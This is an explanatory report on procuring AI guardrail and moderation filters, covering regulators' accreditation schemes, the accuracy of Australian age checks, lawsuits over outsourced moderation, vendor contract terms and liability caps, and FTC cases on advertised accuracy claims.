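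Ofcom's *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to our December 2024 Technology Notices Consultation* (2026) responds to X's request that tools be evaluated on X itself. Ofcom said it doesn't know which platform will use a tool when the tool is being accredited, but would consider a compatibility test before ordering a platform to use it. An accredited tool may therefore never have run on traffic like the platform's own, which is also a concern for guardrail buyers.

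The vendor Cyacomb asked whether Ofcom could approve *hash matching* in general. This method compares a digital fingerprint of each file with those of known illegal files. Ofcom decided to accredit individual products instead. The guardrail results support that choice, since trained classifiers of the same general kind had very different error rates on the same test items.

Under the draft, accreditation means only that Ofcom could consider ordering a platform to use the tool, not that Ofcom endorses it. PUBLIC estimated that setting up the scheme would take 6 to 14 months and assessing each tool another 4 to 9. If the work began when the government published the standards, the first tool would be accredited between July 2027 and August 2028.

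### Age checks in Australia

Since December 2025, Australian law has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms can buy age checks from specialist vendors. Before the law took effect, the government paid for a trial that it says covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that also certifies age-check products, ran the trial.

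Some of the products estimate a person's age from a photograph of their face. One volume of the results, the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025), reports how often six of these products misjudged whether someone was at least 16.

| True age | Wrongly let through | Wrongly turned away |
|---|---:|---:|
| Under 13 | 25.2% | – |
| 13 | 38.3% | – |
| 14 | 59.4% | – |
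| 15 | 73.3% | – |
| 16 | – | 13.9% |
| 17 | – | 8.7% |
| 18 | – | 2.4% |
| 19 | – | 6.3% |
| 20 | – | 4.0% |
| 21 and over | – | 1.4% |

The products let through about 52% of those aged 13 to 15, weighted by the number of tests at each age. The trial counts these cases as false positives because a positive result means the person was judged old enough. A guardrail vendor would call them misses, so error rates can't be safely compared across products without first checking what counts as a "positive".

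The table makes the products look better than they were as a group, because it omits two of the eight vendors for "consistent poor performance", on the grounds that including them would unfairly skew the results. That may be reasonable when describing what good products can do, but a platform choosing among all eight needs to know which two to avoid. The trial's separate test reports on each vendor are a better guide for that. The volume's text also contradicts the table. It reports that the products wrongly turned away 8.5% of 16-year-olds and 2.6% of 17-year-olds, but the table's figures are much higher.

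Despite these results, one of the volume's headline findings is that vendors' performance claims were "generally substantiated". The government announced that age checks were effective. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group whose representative had resigned from the trial's advisory board, pointed to "significant gaps and margins of error".

The disagreement is partly about how platforms should use the products. The trial's report argues that nobody should expect a face scan to separate 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds. A platform should set a buffer around the age limit and send anyone whose estimated age falls inside it to a second check, such as an identity document. An imprecise product can still be a helpful first step when used this way. But the trial also found that few vendors gave clear guidance on how wide the buffer should be, even though this is an important assumption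 of use, and that some of their customers didn't know how to set one.

A platform is responsible for the results of a system it buys. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says in *New regulatory guidance released to support social media industry* that the law puts the onus on platforms, and that it will judge their systems and processes rather than individual accounts. So a supplier's mistake about one child is not automatically a breach by the platform, but the platform can't defend a weak system by saying it bought it from someone else. The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth notes that the regulator's guidance sets no minimum accuracy. Each platform has to decide what error rate is acceptable, much as the insurer did with its limit of 20 misses a month.

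Enforcement has since become tougher. AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government said many children were still using social media, although platforms had removed more than five million accounts. The government planned to double the maximum penalty to A$99 million and to let eSafety demand documents from suppliers of age checks. McConvey's *Australia expands eSafety powers, doubles penalties in platform accountability push* (2026) covered the new powers and penalties in September. If a platform relied on a vendor's brochure, the regulator could now obtain the vendor's internal test results.

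Biometric Update reported that the age-check industry had called for the use of a certified product to be a sufficient defence against lawsuits and enforcement. This would give platforms a strong reason to buy certified products. But if a certified product failed, the platform would be protected, and there might be nobody to hold responsible unless the law also made the vendor liable.

### Human moderators in Nairobi

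Platforms also outsource moderation to people. From 2019, the company Sama employed moderators in Nairobi to review Facebook posts from across sub-Saharan Africa. Sama promoted itself as an ethical employer that lifted people out of poverty. The moderators spent their days looking at killings, sexual violence and child abuse, and many later said the work had damaged their mental health and they had received too little support.

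Sama dismissed Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, after he tried to organize his colleagues. In 2022 he sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta. Sama stopped moderating for Meta the following year and laid off its moderators. More than 180 of them brought a second case against Meta, Sama and Majorel, the contractor that took over the work. They alleged that the dismissals were unlawful and that Majorel had refused to hire people who had worked for Sama. The companies denied wrongdoing.

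Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it and that it had never employed the moderators. In an interim ruling in June 2023, a Nairobi judge found that Meta appeared to be the moderators' principal employer, because they did Meta's work on Meta's systems. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal confirmed that both cases against Meta could go ahead, but it didn't decide whether Meta owed the moderators anything.

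So hiring a contractor didn't keep Meta out of court, and it hadn't in the United States either. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle a claim by American moderators, most of whom worked for contractors. Outsourcing could still come to protect clients more in Kenya, where a bill before the Senate in late 2024 proposed to make the outsourcing company, rather than its client, responsible for workers' claims.

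These cases concern injuries to workers, but another Kenyan case is closer to the insurer's situation. Meareg Amare, an Ethiopian chemistry professor, was murdered in 2021 after Facebook posts attacked him and revealed where he lived. His son says that he reported the posts and that Facebook failed to remove them in time. Sama's Nairobi office was responsible for moderating Ethiopian posts, but the son sued Meta. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear the case.

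The insurer should expect to be sued in the same way if its chatbot gives dangerous advice about the father's heart medicine. Whether the insurer could then recover the money from the vendor would depend mostly on their contract.

### When a supplier closes or is sold

Many websites depended on Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scored comments by how "toxic" they seemed. Google released it in 2017, and by 2021 it was processing about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop. Researchers also used its scores. Language model developers filtered training text with Perspective and then tested the finished models with it, so the same mistake about toxicity could affect both the model and its test.

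Early versions of Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Words for minority groups often appeared in abusive training comments, so the software had learned to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse. Researchers also found that classifiers trained on similar data were more likely to flag tweets in African American English as offensive. Google published research on the problem and retrained its models, but retraining could change the scores for the same text without notice. Researchers who used Perspective to compare this year's model with last year's might therefore have been measuring a change in Perspective.

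Users could see the scores but not the data or decisions behind them. Someone who noticed that harmless comments from one group kept getting high scores could measure how much higher those scores were but could not find the cause. A website could raise its threshold for every comment, which would let more abuse through, or stop using the service.

In *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Google says that it will shut down Perspective API after December 31, 2026, and that it won't directly help customers move to another product. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a discussion among users of the forum software Discourse, some participants suggest switching to a general language model. One forum's administrator replies that the model they tried wasn't good enough and that Perspective is their only toxicity tool.

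Replacing Perspective can take time even if the new classifier works well. A website that hides comments scoring above 0.8 has to choose a new threshold, because a score of 0.8 from the new classifier may correspond to a different detection rate. If the website never labelled comments of its own, it can only choose a threshold that reproduces Perspective's old results, including the mistakes.

Paying customers can lose a service even faster. Twitter bought the moderation company Smyte in 2018 and cut off Smyte's customers almost immediately, even though some had contracts. The chat platform Discord bought Sentropy in 2021, and Sentropy then wound down the products it had sold to others. In both cases the buyer wanted the staff and technology for its own platform.

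Other changes caused less trouble. Microsoft bought the moderation company Two Hat in 2021 and said it would continue to serve existing customers. Microsoft also gave about three years' notice that it would retire its own Azure Content Moderator, and offered a newer product as a replacement. A sale doesn't have to hurt customers, but they have little control over the outcome. Most buyers of guardrail start-ups are security companies that want to keep selling the product, so a sudden shutdown like Smyte's is less likely.

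### What applies to guardrails

The insurer depends on one supplier in almost the same way the platforms did. Its best protection is the set of replies that its nurses labelled for the acceptance test. With those, it can choose a threshold for a new filter and compare that filter with the old one in days. It should also keep the free classifier from its shortlist in working order, because the word rule it holds in reserve is only good enough for a few hours.

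The Australian and Kenyan cases suggest that regulators and injured people will pursue the company that offers the service, even when a supplier made the mistake. The insurer should plan for this and keep its own record of why it chose the filter and which error rates it accepted. It should also define every figure it asks the vendor to report, or the figures may be as uninformative as those in the DSA reports.

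Some features of content moderation have no counterpart in a chatbot. A platform can remove a harmful post an hour after it appears and still keep most of its audience from seeing it, but a chatbot's reply usually has one reader, who may act on it within minutes. Platforms also learn about some mistakes from appeals and user reports, whereas a chatbot user who trusts dangerous advice won't report it.

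The biggest difference is legal. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of content someone else provided. In the EU, the DSA protects a company that hosts users' posts as long as it doesn't know they are illegal, or acts quickly once it does. Under these rules, a platform often owes nothing to a person harmed by a post its moderation tool missed, even if the tool was poor. This is probably why courts have had little reason to decide what a moderation vendor owes its customer.

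The insurer may not have this protection, because its own chatbot writes the reply. It could argue that the model only repeated information from a website or a member's uploaded document, though courts have not settled how widely that argument applies. The argument would be much harder to make for advice the model composed itself, such as telling a member to skip her tablets for a week. An undetected harmful reply could therefore cost the insurer far more than an undetected harmful post costs a platform, which gives the insurer a stronger reason to get the vendor's promises in writing.

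## Writing the contract

If a filter passes the insurer's acceptance test but later gets worse, the vendor owes the insurer only what the contract, or the law governing it, requires. Most vendors offer a standard contract that their own lawyers drafted, so the insurer should read it before deciding what to ask for.

### What AWS and Microsoft promise in writing

AWS and Microsoft both publish their standard terms. A large customer may negotiate a separate agreement, but a customer that signs up online gets roughly this:

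| | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised performance | Blocks "up to 88%" of harmful content | "Detect and block" harmful content, with no figure |
| Promised performance | Uptime | Whatever its service level agreement covers |
| Other warranties | None: the service comes "as is" | None for online services |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees for the service at fault | 12 months' fees for the service |
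| Losses excluded | Indirect losses; lost profits, revenue, customers and goodwill | Indirect losses; lost profits and revenue; business interruption |
| Vendor covers outside claims about | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Customer covers outside claims about | Its use of the service, among others | Intellectual property and breaches of the acceptable use policy |
| Who must test | The customer, if the AI makes decisions that affect health or safety | The customer, "thoroughly, continuously" |

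Microsoft last updated this agreement in 2019 but still posts it. Its newer customer agreement has a similar 12-month cap for subscriptions, according to the clause database Law Insider.

AWS's product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, advertises that the product blocks "up to" 88% of harmful content. That figure is a maximum, so a filter that blocked 40% would also fit the description. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities* calls the same 88% "accuracy", which is a different measure from the share of harmful content blocked.

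AWS also sells a feature that uses formal logic to check replies against a customer's rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that replies follow those rules. The product page claims "up to 99% accuracy" for the same feature, which allows for some errors. In its customer agreement, AWS does not warrant that any of its services will be error-free.

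AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* offers customers credits when Bedrock, the service that includes the guardrail, is down too often. The credit is 10% of the month's charges if uptime falls below 99.9%, 25% below 99%, and 100% below 95%. In a 30-day month, that means about 43 minutes, 7 hours and 36 hours of downtime. A request counts as failed only if it returns a particular server error, so a guardrail could approve every dangerous reply and still have 100% uptime. The agreement dates from 2023 and counts requests to models, so it may not cover calls to the guardrail alone.

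Some other terms matter more to a health insurer than to most customers. AWS states that its AI services are not intended for critical systems that may lead to serious injury or death. Customers may use the services to support healthcare but may not rely on them alone for clinical decisions, and are responsible for any resulting liability. AWS's responsible AI policy also makes customers responsible for all advice given through its AI services. The insurer wants the filter because bad advice could put a member in hospital, but these terms leave that risk with the insurer.

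The customer agreement also weakens the line-by-line answers the insurer collected from its shortlist. AWS states that the agreement replaces all earlier statements and that AWS is not bound by terms in a request for proposal or a questionnaire. If a salesperson had written "yes, 98%" beside the insurer's requirement, AWS could argue that the answer had no contractual force.

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's losses, usually from claims by outsiders. Under AWS's standard agreement, the insurer indemnifies AWS, the filter's vendor, for injuries, though the insurer might expect the reverse. If the father who halved his heart medicine sued both companies, AWS could ask the insurer to pay for AWS's defence and any damages, as far as the law permits, and the cap wouldn't limit this payment.

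Both vendors are more generous about copyright. AWS promises to defend customers, without any cap, against claims that the output of certain AI services infringes someone's intellectual property. The guardrail is not one of these services, but it may still matter, because a customer who fails to turn on available filters can lose this protection. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets a similar condition for services with adjustable safety systems. So vendors can accept uncapped liability for an AI risk when they think they can control it, and they use filters to control it. This is useful to raise when a vendor says it cannot make any exception to its cap.

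Microsoft claims less than AWS in its marketing. It gives no detection rate for the filter on its product page or in its product terms, and on the product page it tells customers to always do their own testing. Microsoft does warrant for one year that software customers install themselves will perform substantially as its documentation describes, with repair or a refund as the only remedy. The insurer could ask for the same warranty for an online filter.

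### When an advertised figure becomes a promise

An *express warranty* is a promise that the seller actually makes about a product. Under the Uniform Commercial Code's rules on the sale of goods, which nearly every US state has adopted, a factual statement can be a warranty even if the seller never uses that word. The statement must be part of the "basis of the bargain", which roughly means that it helped shape the deal. "Catches 99% of harmful replies" is specific enough to qualify, but "up to 88%" is much harder to enforce, and "industry-leading" is sales talk.

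The law can also add *implied warranties* that the seller never stated. One is that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. Another is that they are fit for the buyer's particular purpose, which applies when the seller knows that purpose and the buyer relies on the seller's expertise, as the insurer might after sending the vendor its requirement. The words "as is" normally remove both. The Code requires some disclaimers to be conspicuous, which is why vendors print them in capitals.

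US courts have often applied these rules to packaged software, but they are less likely to apply them to cloud services. Many guardrails are cloud services, so the insurer may have to rely on ordinary contract law and whatever promises it obtained in writing.

If an "as is" clause conflicts with a specific promise in the same contract, a court will usually enforce the promise. A figure that appears only in a brochure protects the buyer much less, because most vendors add a *merger clause*, also called an entire agreement clause, which makes the signed document the complete agreement. US courts then generally refuse to let a buyer use earlier statements to add to the contract or contradict it. Fraud can be an exception, though states differ on when.

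English law reaches similar results in a different way. A statement made before signing can become a term of the contract or remain a *representation*, a statement that persuaded the other side to sign. The buyer may recover damages for a false representation even if the seller was careless rather than dishonest. A clause that excludes this liability must be clear and reasonable, and a company can't exclude liability for its own fraud.

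In 2010 the English High Court found that the IT company EDS had won a contract with the broadcaster BSkyB by falsely claiming to have properly analysed how long the work would take. The contract capped EDS's liability at £30 million, but the cap did not apply to fraud, and EDS settled for £318 million. A guardrail vendor would run the same risk if it invented a test result, but probably not if it quoted a genuine result from an easy test.

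The insurer can avoid most of these arguments by copying the figure into the contract, together with the test items, settings and product version. If the vendor refuses to include a figure it advertises, the insurer has reason to doubt that figure.

### What a cap leaves of a €3 million loss

The insurer budgeted $2,000 a month for one filter. Suppose it instead buys a package for all its chat and email services, at €120,000 a year. An update then breaks the medication check, several members are hurt, and the insurer loses €3 million: €1.9 million in compensation, €400,000 in legal and investigation costs, and €700,000 from customers who leave.

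Under a cap of 12 months' fees, the insurer can recover at most:

€120,000 ÷ €3,000,000 = 4%

The insurer may get less. AWS's terms exclude the value of lost customers, so the €700,000 would not count. The vendor would probably argue that the compensation was *consequential loss*, which depends on the buyer's particular circumstances rather than following directly from the breach. If a court agreed and treated the legal costs the same way, the insurer would recover nothing.

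AWS and Microsoft base the cap on the fees paid in the 12 months before the claim arose. If the insurer pays monthly and the filter fails after two months, the insurer will have paid only €20,000, and the cap falls to 0.7% of the loss. Only fees for the service at fault count, so a multimillion-euro cloud bill for other services wouldn't raise the cap. A buyer that negotiates a lower price also lowers the cap. At $2,000 a month, it would be $24,000 after 12 months.

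### Why courts often uphold low caps

US courts have decided many similar disputes about burglar and fire alarms. An alarm, like a guardrail, costs far less than the harm it should prevent, and it can fail without anyone noticing.

In *Better Food Markets v. American District Telegraph* (1953), an alarm company was slow to alert the police, and burglars took about $36,000 from a food store. The contract limited the company's liability to $50, and California's Supreme Court upheld the limit because nobody could have known in advance how much a burglar would take, or whether a prompt call would have prevented the theft. Later courts have added that the alarm company charges for a service rather than for insurance, and that the customer knows best what the property is worth and can insure it.

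The main exception in many states is *gross negligence*, which means extreme carelessness rather than an ordinary mistake. New York's highest court distinguished the two in a pair of cases. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a fire alarm company's dispatcher ignored signals from a Manhattan skyscraper, apparently believing that the alarm was out of service. The court held that this could be gross negligence, in which case the contract would not protect the company. A year later, in *Colnaghi v. Jewelers Protection Services*, thieves entered an art gallery through a skylight that the alarm company had failed to wire. The court considered this ordinary negligence at most and upheld the contract's protection.

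In a third case, from 2012, a bank alleged that its alarm companies had known for weeks, if not months, that the equipment was malfunctioning and had done nothing. The same court said such conduct could be gross negligence.

A filter that missed 3% of dangerous replies instead of the promised 2% would resemble the case of the unwired skylight. A vendor that knew an update had disabled the medication check and told nobody would be closer to the bank's alarm companies. Keeping logs and reporting faults to the vendor in writing is also useful because these records help show what the vendor knew.

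The comparison with alarms is limited because a shop owner can see what is in the shop and insure the stock, but an insurer can't easily see how a vendor's classifier works or when it has changed. The vendor is better placed to prevent classifier failures, which weakens the case for a very low cap on its liability. Courts may still enforce such a cap between two companies that had lawyers and a choice of suppliers.

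Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against CrowdStrike is testing these rules on security software. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent customers a defective update to its Falcon software, which crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta cancelled 7,000 flights and put its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, partly offset by $50 million saved on fuel, Gizmodo reported. Delta sued in a Georgia state court, and CrowdStrike filed its own suit in federal court. According to ASIS International, CrowdStrike's suit relied on its contract's liability limit and exclusion of consequential damages. CrowdStrike also blamed Delta's old IT systems for the airline's slow recovery.

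In its first major ruling, in May 2025, the state court allowed Delta to try to prove gross negligence (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. In Georgia, as in New York, a contract generally can't protect a company from liability for gross negligence, so this allegation could decide whether the cap applies.

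Delta had less success with its complaints about earlier promises. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that the judge rejected its fraudulent inducement claim over statements made before the companies signed their contract in June 2022. Delta had already withdrawn a product liability claim. CrowdStrike's lawyer predicted that Delta would lose or recover only "single-digit millions of dollars", less than 2% of the $550 million.

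The ruling let the case continue but did not decide who was right. No court seems to have ruled on the cap yet, so Delta's case does not show that a customer can defeat one. Investors who sued over the same outage have lost in a lower court. Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026) reports that they had not alleged enough to show that executives had a motive to mislead them or were severely reckless. A buyer that accuses its vendor of lying will probably need stronger evidence than one that accuses it of carelessness.

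English courts can strike down a cap even without gross negligence. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a company can't limit its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. Many other limits in standard terms must be reasonable, judged by what the parties knew when they signed. The Act normally doesn't protect a foreign buyer whose only link to English law is a clause choosing it.

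Two software cases show how the test works. St Albans council set its local tax too low because software from the company ICL overstated the local population. ICL's standard terms capped its liability at £100,000, although it had £50 million of insurance. In 1996 the Court of Appeal agreed that the cap was unreasonable. Five years later, in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson*, the same court upheld a cap of just over £100,000 on a claim for more than £5 million. Both companies were experienced, and the buyer had negotiated some of the terms. The insurer has lawyers and several possible suppliers, so it should assume that a court would uphold a cap in its contract.

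### Clauses to ask for

In the most important clause, the vendor promises to meet the insurer's error limits. The wording has to account for chance. The acceptance test allows at most 12 misses in 1,000 dangerous replies, but a filter within the 2% limit could easily miss 13, so the vendor will reasonably object if 13 misses count as a breach.

A separate threshold for breach solves this. If the true miss rate were exactly 2%, the filter would miss 29 or more of 1,000 harmful replies only about 3% of the time. The parties could agree that 29 or more misses is a breach and that 13 to 28 leads to another test with new replies. The same thresholds work for false positives, where the limit is 0.2% of 10,000 harmless replies.

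The table gives sample wording for a lawyer to adapt. The numbers fit the running example.

| Subject | Sample wording | Likely objection | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | "In each test under Schedule 1, the Filter will miss fewer than 29 of 1,000 dangerous replies and flag fewer than 29 of 10,000 harmless replies." | The vendor can't control the customer's traffic. | Fix the settings, and let both sides check the labels after the test. |
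| Changes | "The Vendor will give 30 days' notice before changing the Filter's model, rules or default settings, and will keep the previous version available for 90 days." | New attacks need a response within hours. | Allow urgent fixes, with notice within 24 hours. |
| Testing | "The Customer may test the Filter at any time, itself or through others, and may publish the results and method." | Publication could help attackers. | Give the vendor 30 days to fix a weakness first. |
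| Logs | "For each check, the Vendor will return the verdict, score, settings and version of the Filter." | Storing logs is expensive and risky. | The customer stores them. |
| Incidents | "The Vendor will notify the Customer within 72 hours of learning of any fault or attack that materially lowers the detection rate." | Other customers' incidents are confidential. | Describe the fault without naming the customer. |
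| Credits | "The Customer will pay half the monthly fee while the Filter fails the test. After two months it may end the contract and recover prepaid fees." | Credits should be the only remedy. | Accept this for downtime, but not for missed replies. |
| Cap | "The Vendor's liability for breach of the clauses on error rates, changes and incidents will not exceed ten times the annual fees." | The price assumes a low cap. | Offer a higher fee or accept a lower multiple. |
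| Earlier answers | "The Vendor's answers in Schedule 2 form part of this agreement and prevail over its standard terms." | Sales staff can't make legal promises. | Attach only the answers that matter, after the vendor's lawyers have read them. |

The clause on testing should be among the easiest to get. AWS already lets customers test its services and publish the results, provided they disclose enough for others to repeat the test and let AWS test their products in return.

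The higher cap would let the insurer recover up to €1.2 million, or 40% of its €3 million loss. The contract must also list the recoverable losses, including compensation to injured people, the cost of an investigation and the price of a replacement filter. Otherwise, the vendor could accept the higher cap and still argue that most of the loss was consequential.

The insurer should also ask for the right to end the contract, or to receive several more months of service, if another company buys the vendor. It should delete or narrow any promise to cover the vendor's losses from third-party claims, at least where the filter's own failure caused the injury. These terms only divide the cost between the two companies and can't take away an injured member's claim, since she never signed the contract.

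### When a buyer can insist

A vendor has a financial reason to resist a higher cap. Suppose it has 100 customers like the insurer, and each has a 1% chance a year of a €3 million loss caused by the filter. Full cover would cost the vendor an average of €30,000 a year per customer, a quarter of the fee. But all 100 customers use the same filter, so one bad update could bring claims for €300 million at once against a vendor with annual revenue of €12 million. The insurer is therefore more likely to get a cap set at a fixed multiple of the fees than unlimited liability.

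The insurer's bargaining power depends mostly on how much the vendor wants the sale. A start-up that needs its first well-known health customer may agree to terms that a large cloud provider would never discuss for a $24,000-a-year contract. But the start-up's promise is worth less if it has only €500,000 in the bank, so the insurer should ask for its accounts and proof of insurance. With a large provider, the insurer can negotiate when it renews its whole cloud contract, which is worth far more than the filter.

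The insurer has the most bargaining power before it signs, while it can still choose another product on the shortlist. The free classifier adds to that power if its results are close to the paid filter's. Public buyers can cite mandatory terms, such as the GSA's clause on notice and testing, and a private buyer can ask for the terms the vendor already gives the government.

An insurer with little bargaining power should concentrate on notice of changes, the right to test and the right to leave, because the vendor gives up little by agreeing to them. Some standard terms already include part of this. AWS customers can close their accounts at any time, and both AWS and Microsoft normally give 12 months' notice before they remove a major feature. Neither company's notice promise covers a change that makes a feature less accurate without removing it. AWS can also end the whole agreement on 30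 days' notice.

Regulation can help too. Insurers in the EU must generally follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial companies since January 2025. It requires their contracts with technology suppliers to cover service levels and help during incidents. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include precise performance targets and rights to inspect and audit the supplier. A support chatbot may not serve such a function, but the vendor probably already has terms for customers whose systems do.

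The EU's AI Act has a narrower rule for suppliers of AI components. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and a company that supplies a component for it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. A "provider" is, roughly, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The insurer could be the provider, with the guardrail vendor as its supplier.

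The rule applies only if the system is high-risk. A chatbot that answers questions about claim forms probably is not, but an AI system that assesses risk or sets prices for health insurance is. The Act's duties for such systems start in December 2027. Suppliers that release a component to the public under a free, open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The rule would therefore not get the insurer a written agreement for its free classifier, even if the insurer's system were high-risk.

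*ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey et al., 2025) lists the relationship between component suppliers and providers of high-risk AI systems among those that Irish regulators need to map. It also warns that uncertainty about the Act may burden public bodies and smaller companies most. These organisations have fewer lawyers to negotiate such agreements, so they would benefit from the voluntary model terms that the EU's AI Office may publish.

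The insurer can use Article 25(4) to obtain the evidence it needs, but it has to negotiate the 98% detection rate and the higher liability cap itself, because the article sets no minimum for either. A vendor could hand over its test results, give the insurer technical access, and still sell the filter "as is" with liability limited to a year's fees.

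## Challenging a misleading claim under consumer protection law

A vendor's contract can limit what it owes the insurer, but it can't make false advertising legal. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC is not a party to the insurer's contract, so the vendor can't use an "as is" clause or a liability cap against the agency.

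The insurer can't sue under Section 5. It can send its test results and a copy of the advertisement to the FTC, but the agency chooses its own cases. The FTC also rarely discloses an inquiry into an advertiser's evidence before completing it, so the insurer might hear nothing for a long time.

### How the FTC would judge a 99% claim

The FTC (1983) considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who act reasonably and concerns something that matters to their choice. The agency doesn't have to find a buyer who believed the claim.

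Suppose the filter's vendor advertises to health companies that its product "catches 99% of harmful replies". The FTC would first determine what the whole advertisement conveys to a reasonable member of its audience, taking into account what a professional audience knows. The vendor could argue that security engineers know a detection rate depends on the settings and the test material, so none would expect 99% on every kind of text. But an engineer at a health insurer would still reasonably assume that "harmful replies" includes bad medical advice. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the vendor is liable for the false one. A footnote saying "measured on hate speech" might not help, because readers may look only at the headline.

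A missing false positive rate is harder to challenge. An omission is deceptive only if the rest of the advertisement misleads without the missing fact. If the filter reaches 99% only at a setting that also blocks one harmless reply in ten, few buyers could use that setting, and the FTC could treat the 99% figure on its own as a half-truth. If the filter blocks only one harmless reply in 1,000 at that setting, the vendor has left out useful information but has not misled buyers.

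Vague wording may protect a vendor less under consumer protection law than in a contract dispute. After a 2012 study of window advertisements, FTC staff advised companies that make "up to" claims to ensure that customers are likely to get the maximum in normal use. On that view, a vendor that claims to block "up to 88%" of harmful content needs evidence that its product blocks about 88% for typical customers.

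Next, the FTC would ask whether the claim is *material*, meaning likely to affect a buyer's decision. The agency presumes that express claims and claims about safety or performance are material, so this step is easy to satisfy.

The last step concerns *substantiation*, the evidence an advertiser must already hold when it makes a factual claim. A vendor that publishes a figure before testing it has broken the law even if the test later confirms the figure, although the FTC may decide not to pursue the case. The amount of evidence required depends on six factors: the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of the evidence, and the amount experts consider reasonable. For a filter against dangerous medication advice, these factors point to a demanding standard, because a false claim could put someone in hospital, while collecting 1,000 dangerous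 replies takes nurses roughly 400 hours.

The standard shouldn't be so demanding that honest vendors stay silent. Three former FTC officials, Beales, Muris and Pitofsky (2012), defend the flexible approach in *In Defense of the Pfizer Factors* because the FTC can err by allowing a false claim or by banning a true one. If the agency demanded a separate test on every customer's traffic, even vendors whose filters work well couldn't publish a general figure. A vendor can avoid the problem by naming the kind of text it tested.

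The FTC can win by showing either that a claim is false or that the advertiser had no reasonable basis for it. The second is often easier to prove for a guardrail, because the agency doesn't have to measure the filter's true detection rate. The table applies these rules to the 99% claim. Its results are predictions, since the FTC doesn't seem to have brought a case against a guardrail vendor.

| Vendor's evidence for the 99% | Likely result |
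|---|---|
| None at first; a later test found 99% | A violation, though the FTC might not pursue it |
| A test on hateful and violent text | No reasonable basis for a claim about medical advice |
| A test on 1,000 dangerous medical replies, with the filter's version and settings on record | Probably enough |
| The same test, but the vendor has since replaced the model inside the filter | Too weak until the vendor repeats the test |
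| A test by the vendor's own staff, advertised as "independent" | Deceptive about the test, even if the filter does catch 99% |

### Four settled cases

The four closest cases concern other products whose customers couldn't easily check what they had bought. All settled without an admission of wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

| Company and customers | Claim | Remedy | What the settlement did not require |
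|---|---|---|---|
| Workado: marketers and other writers | 98% accuracy at telling AI-written from human text | Evidence for future claims; test records; an email to subscribers | Any payment, outside testing or minimum accuracy |
| Evolv: schools and other venues | Scanners detect all weapons and ignore harmless items | Evidence for future claims; a right for some schools to cancel | Refunds, or a right to cancel for other customers |
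| accessiBe: website owners | Software makes any website accessible to people with disabilities | $1 million; evidence for future claims; disclosure of one limit | Any improvement to the product |
| Pieces Technologies: hospitals | Fewer than one severe error in 100,000 | Disclosures about accuracy for five years | Any payment |

**Workado** is the closest match because it also sold a text classifier. According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company advertised 98.3% accuracy and charged $49 a month for unlimited use. Its model came from students in Norway, who had trained it for an undergraduate thesis on research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT, then made it available online. Workado took its accuracy figure from the students' tests on academic text, but promoted the detector mainly for marketing and other everyday writing. The students had also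 published test results for that kind of writing, on which the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The 53.2% figure is a detection rate, but the FTC's announcement reported it as 53% accuracy, and an official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". If both figures in the complaint come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human texts, while a coin toss would have flagged half. The detector still fell far short of 98.3%, but the complaint's figures are the better ones to cite.

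Buyers can make Workado's mistake too. Suppose the insurer downloads a free classifier and, relying only on the developer's published test, tells its members that a filter catches 99% of dangerous replies. Nobody would have checked that figure on the insurer's kind of text. State regulators would be more likely than the FTC to act against an insurer, because federal law leaves most regulation of insurance to the states.

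The FTC's August 2025 final order against Workado contains a useful list of the records a classifier's vendor should keep. Workado must save its test data and methods, and record the mix of categories in the data, any steps it took to keep training examples out of the test, and why the data suits the product's expected use. For five years after a claim last appears, it must also keep any test or complaint that casts doubt on the claim. The insurer can ask a guardrail vendor for the same records.

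Two advocacy groups wanted the FTC to require outside testing as well. The agency refused, saying that the duty to hold evidence was enough. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing. A vendor therefore can't be sure how large or how recent its test must be.

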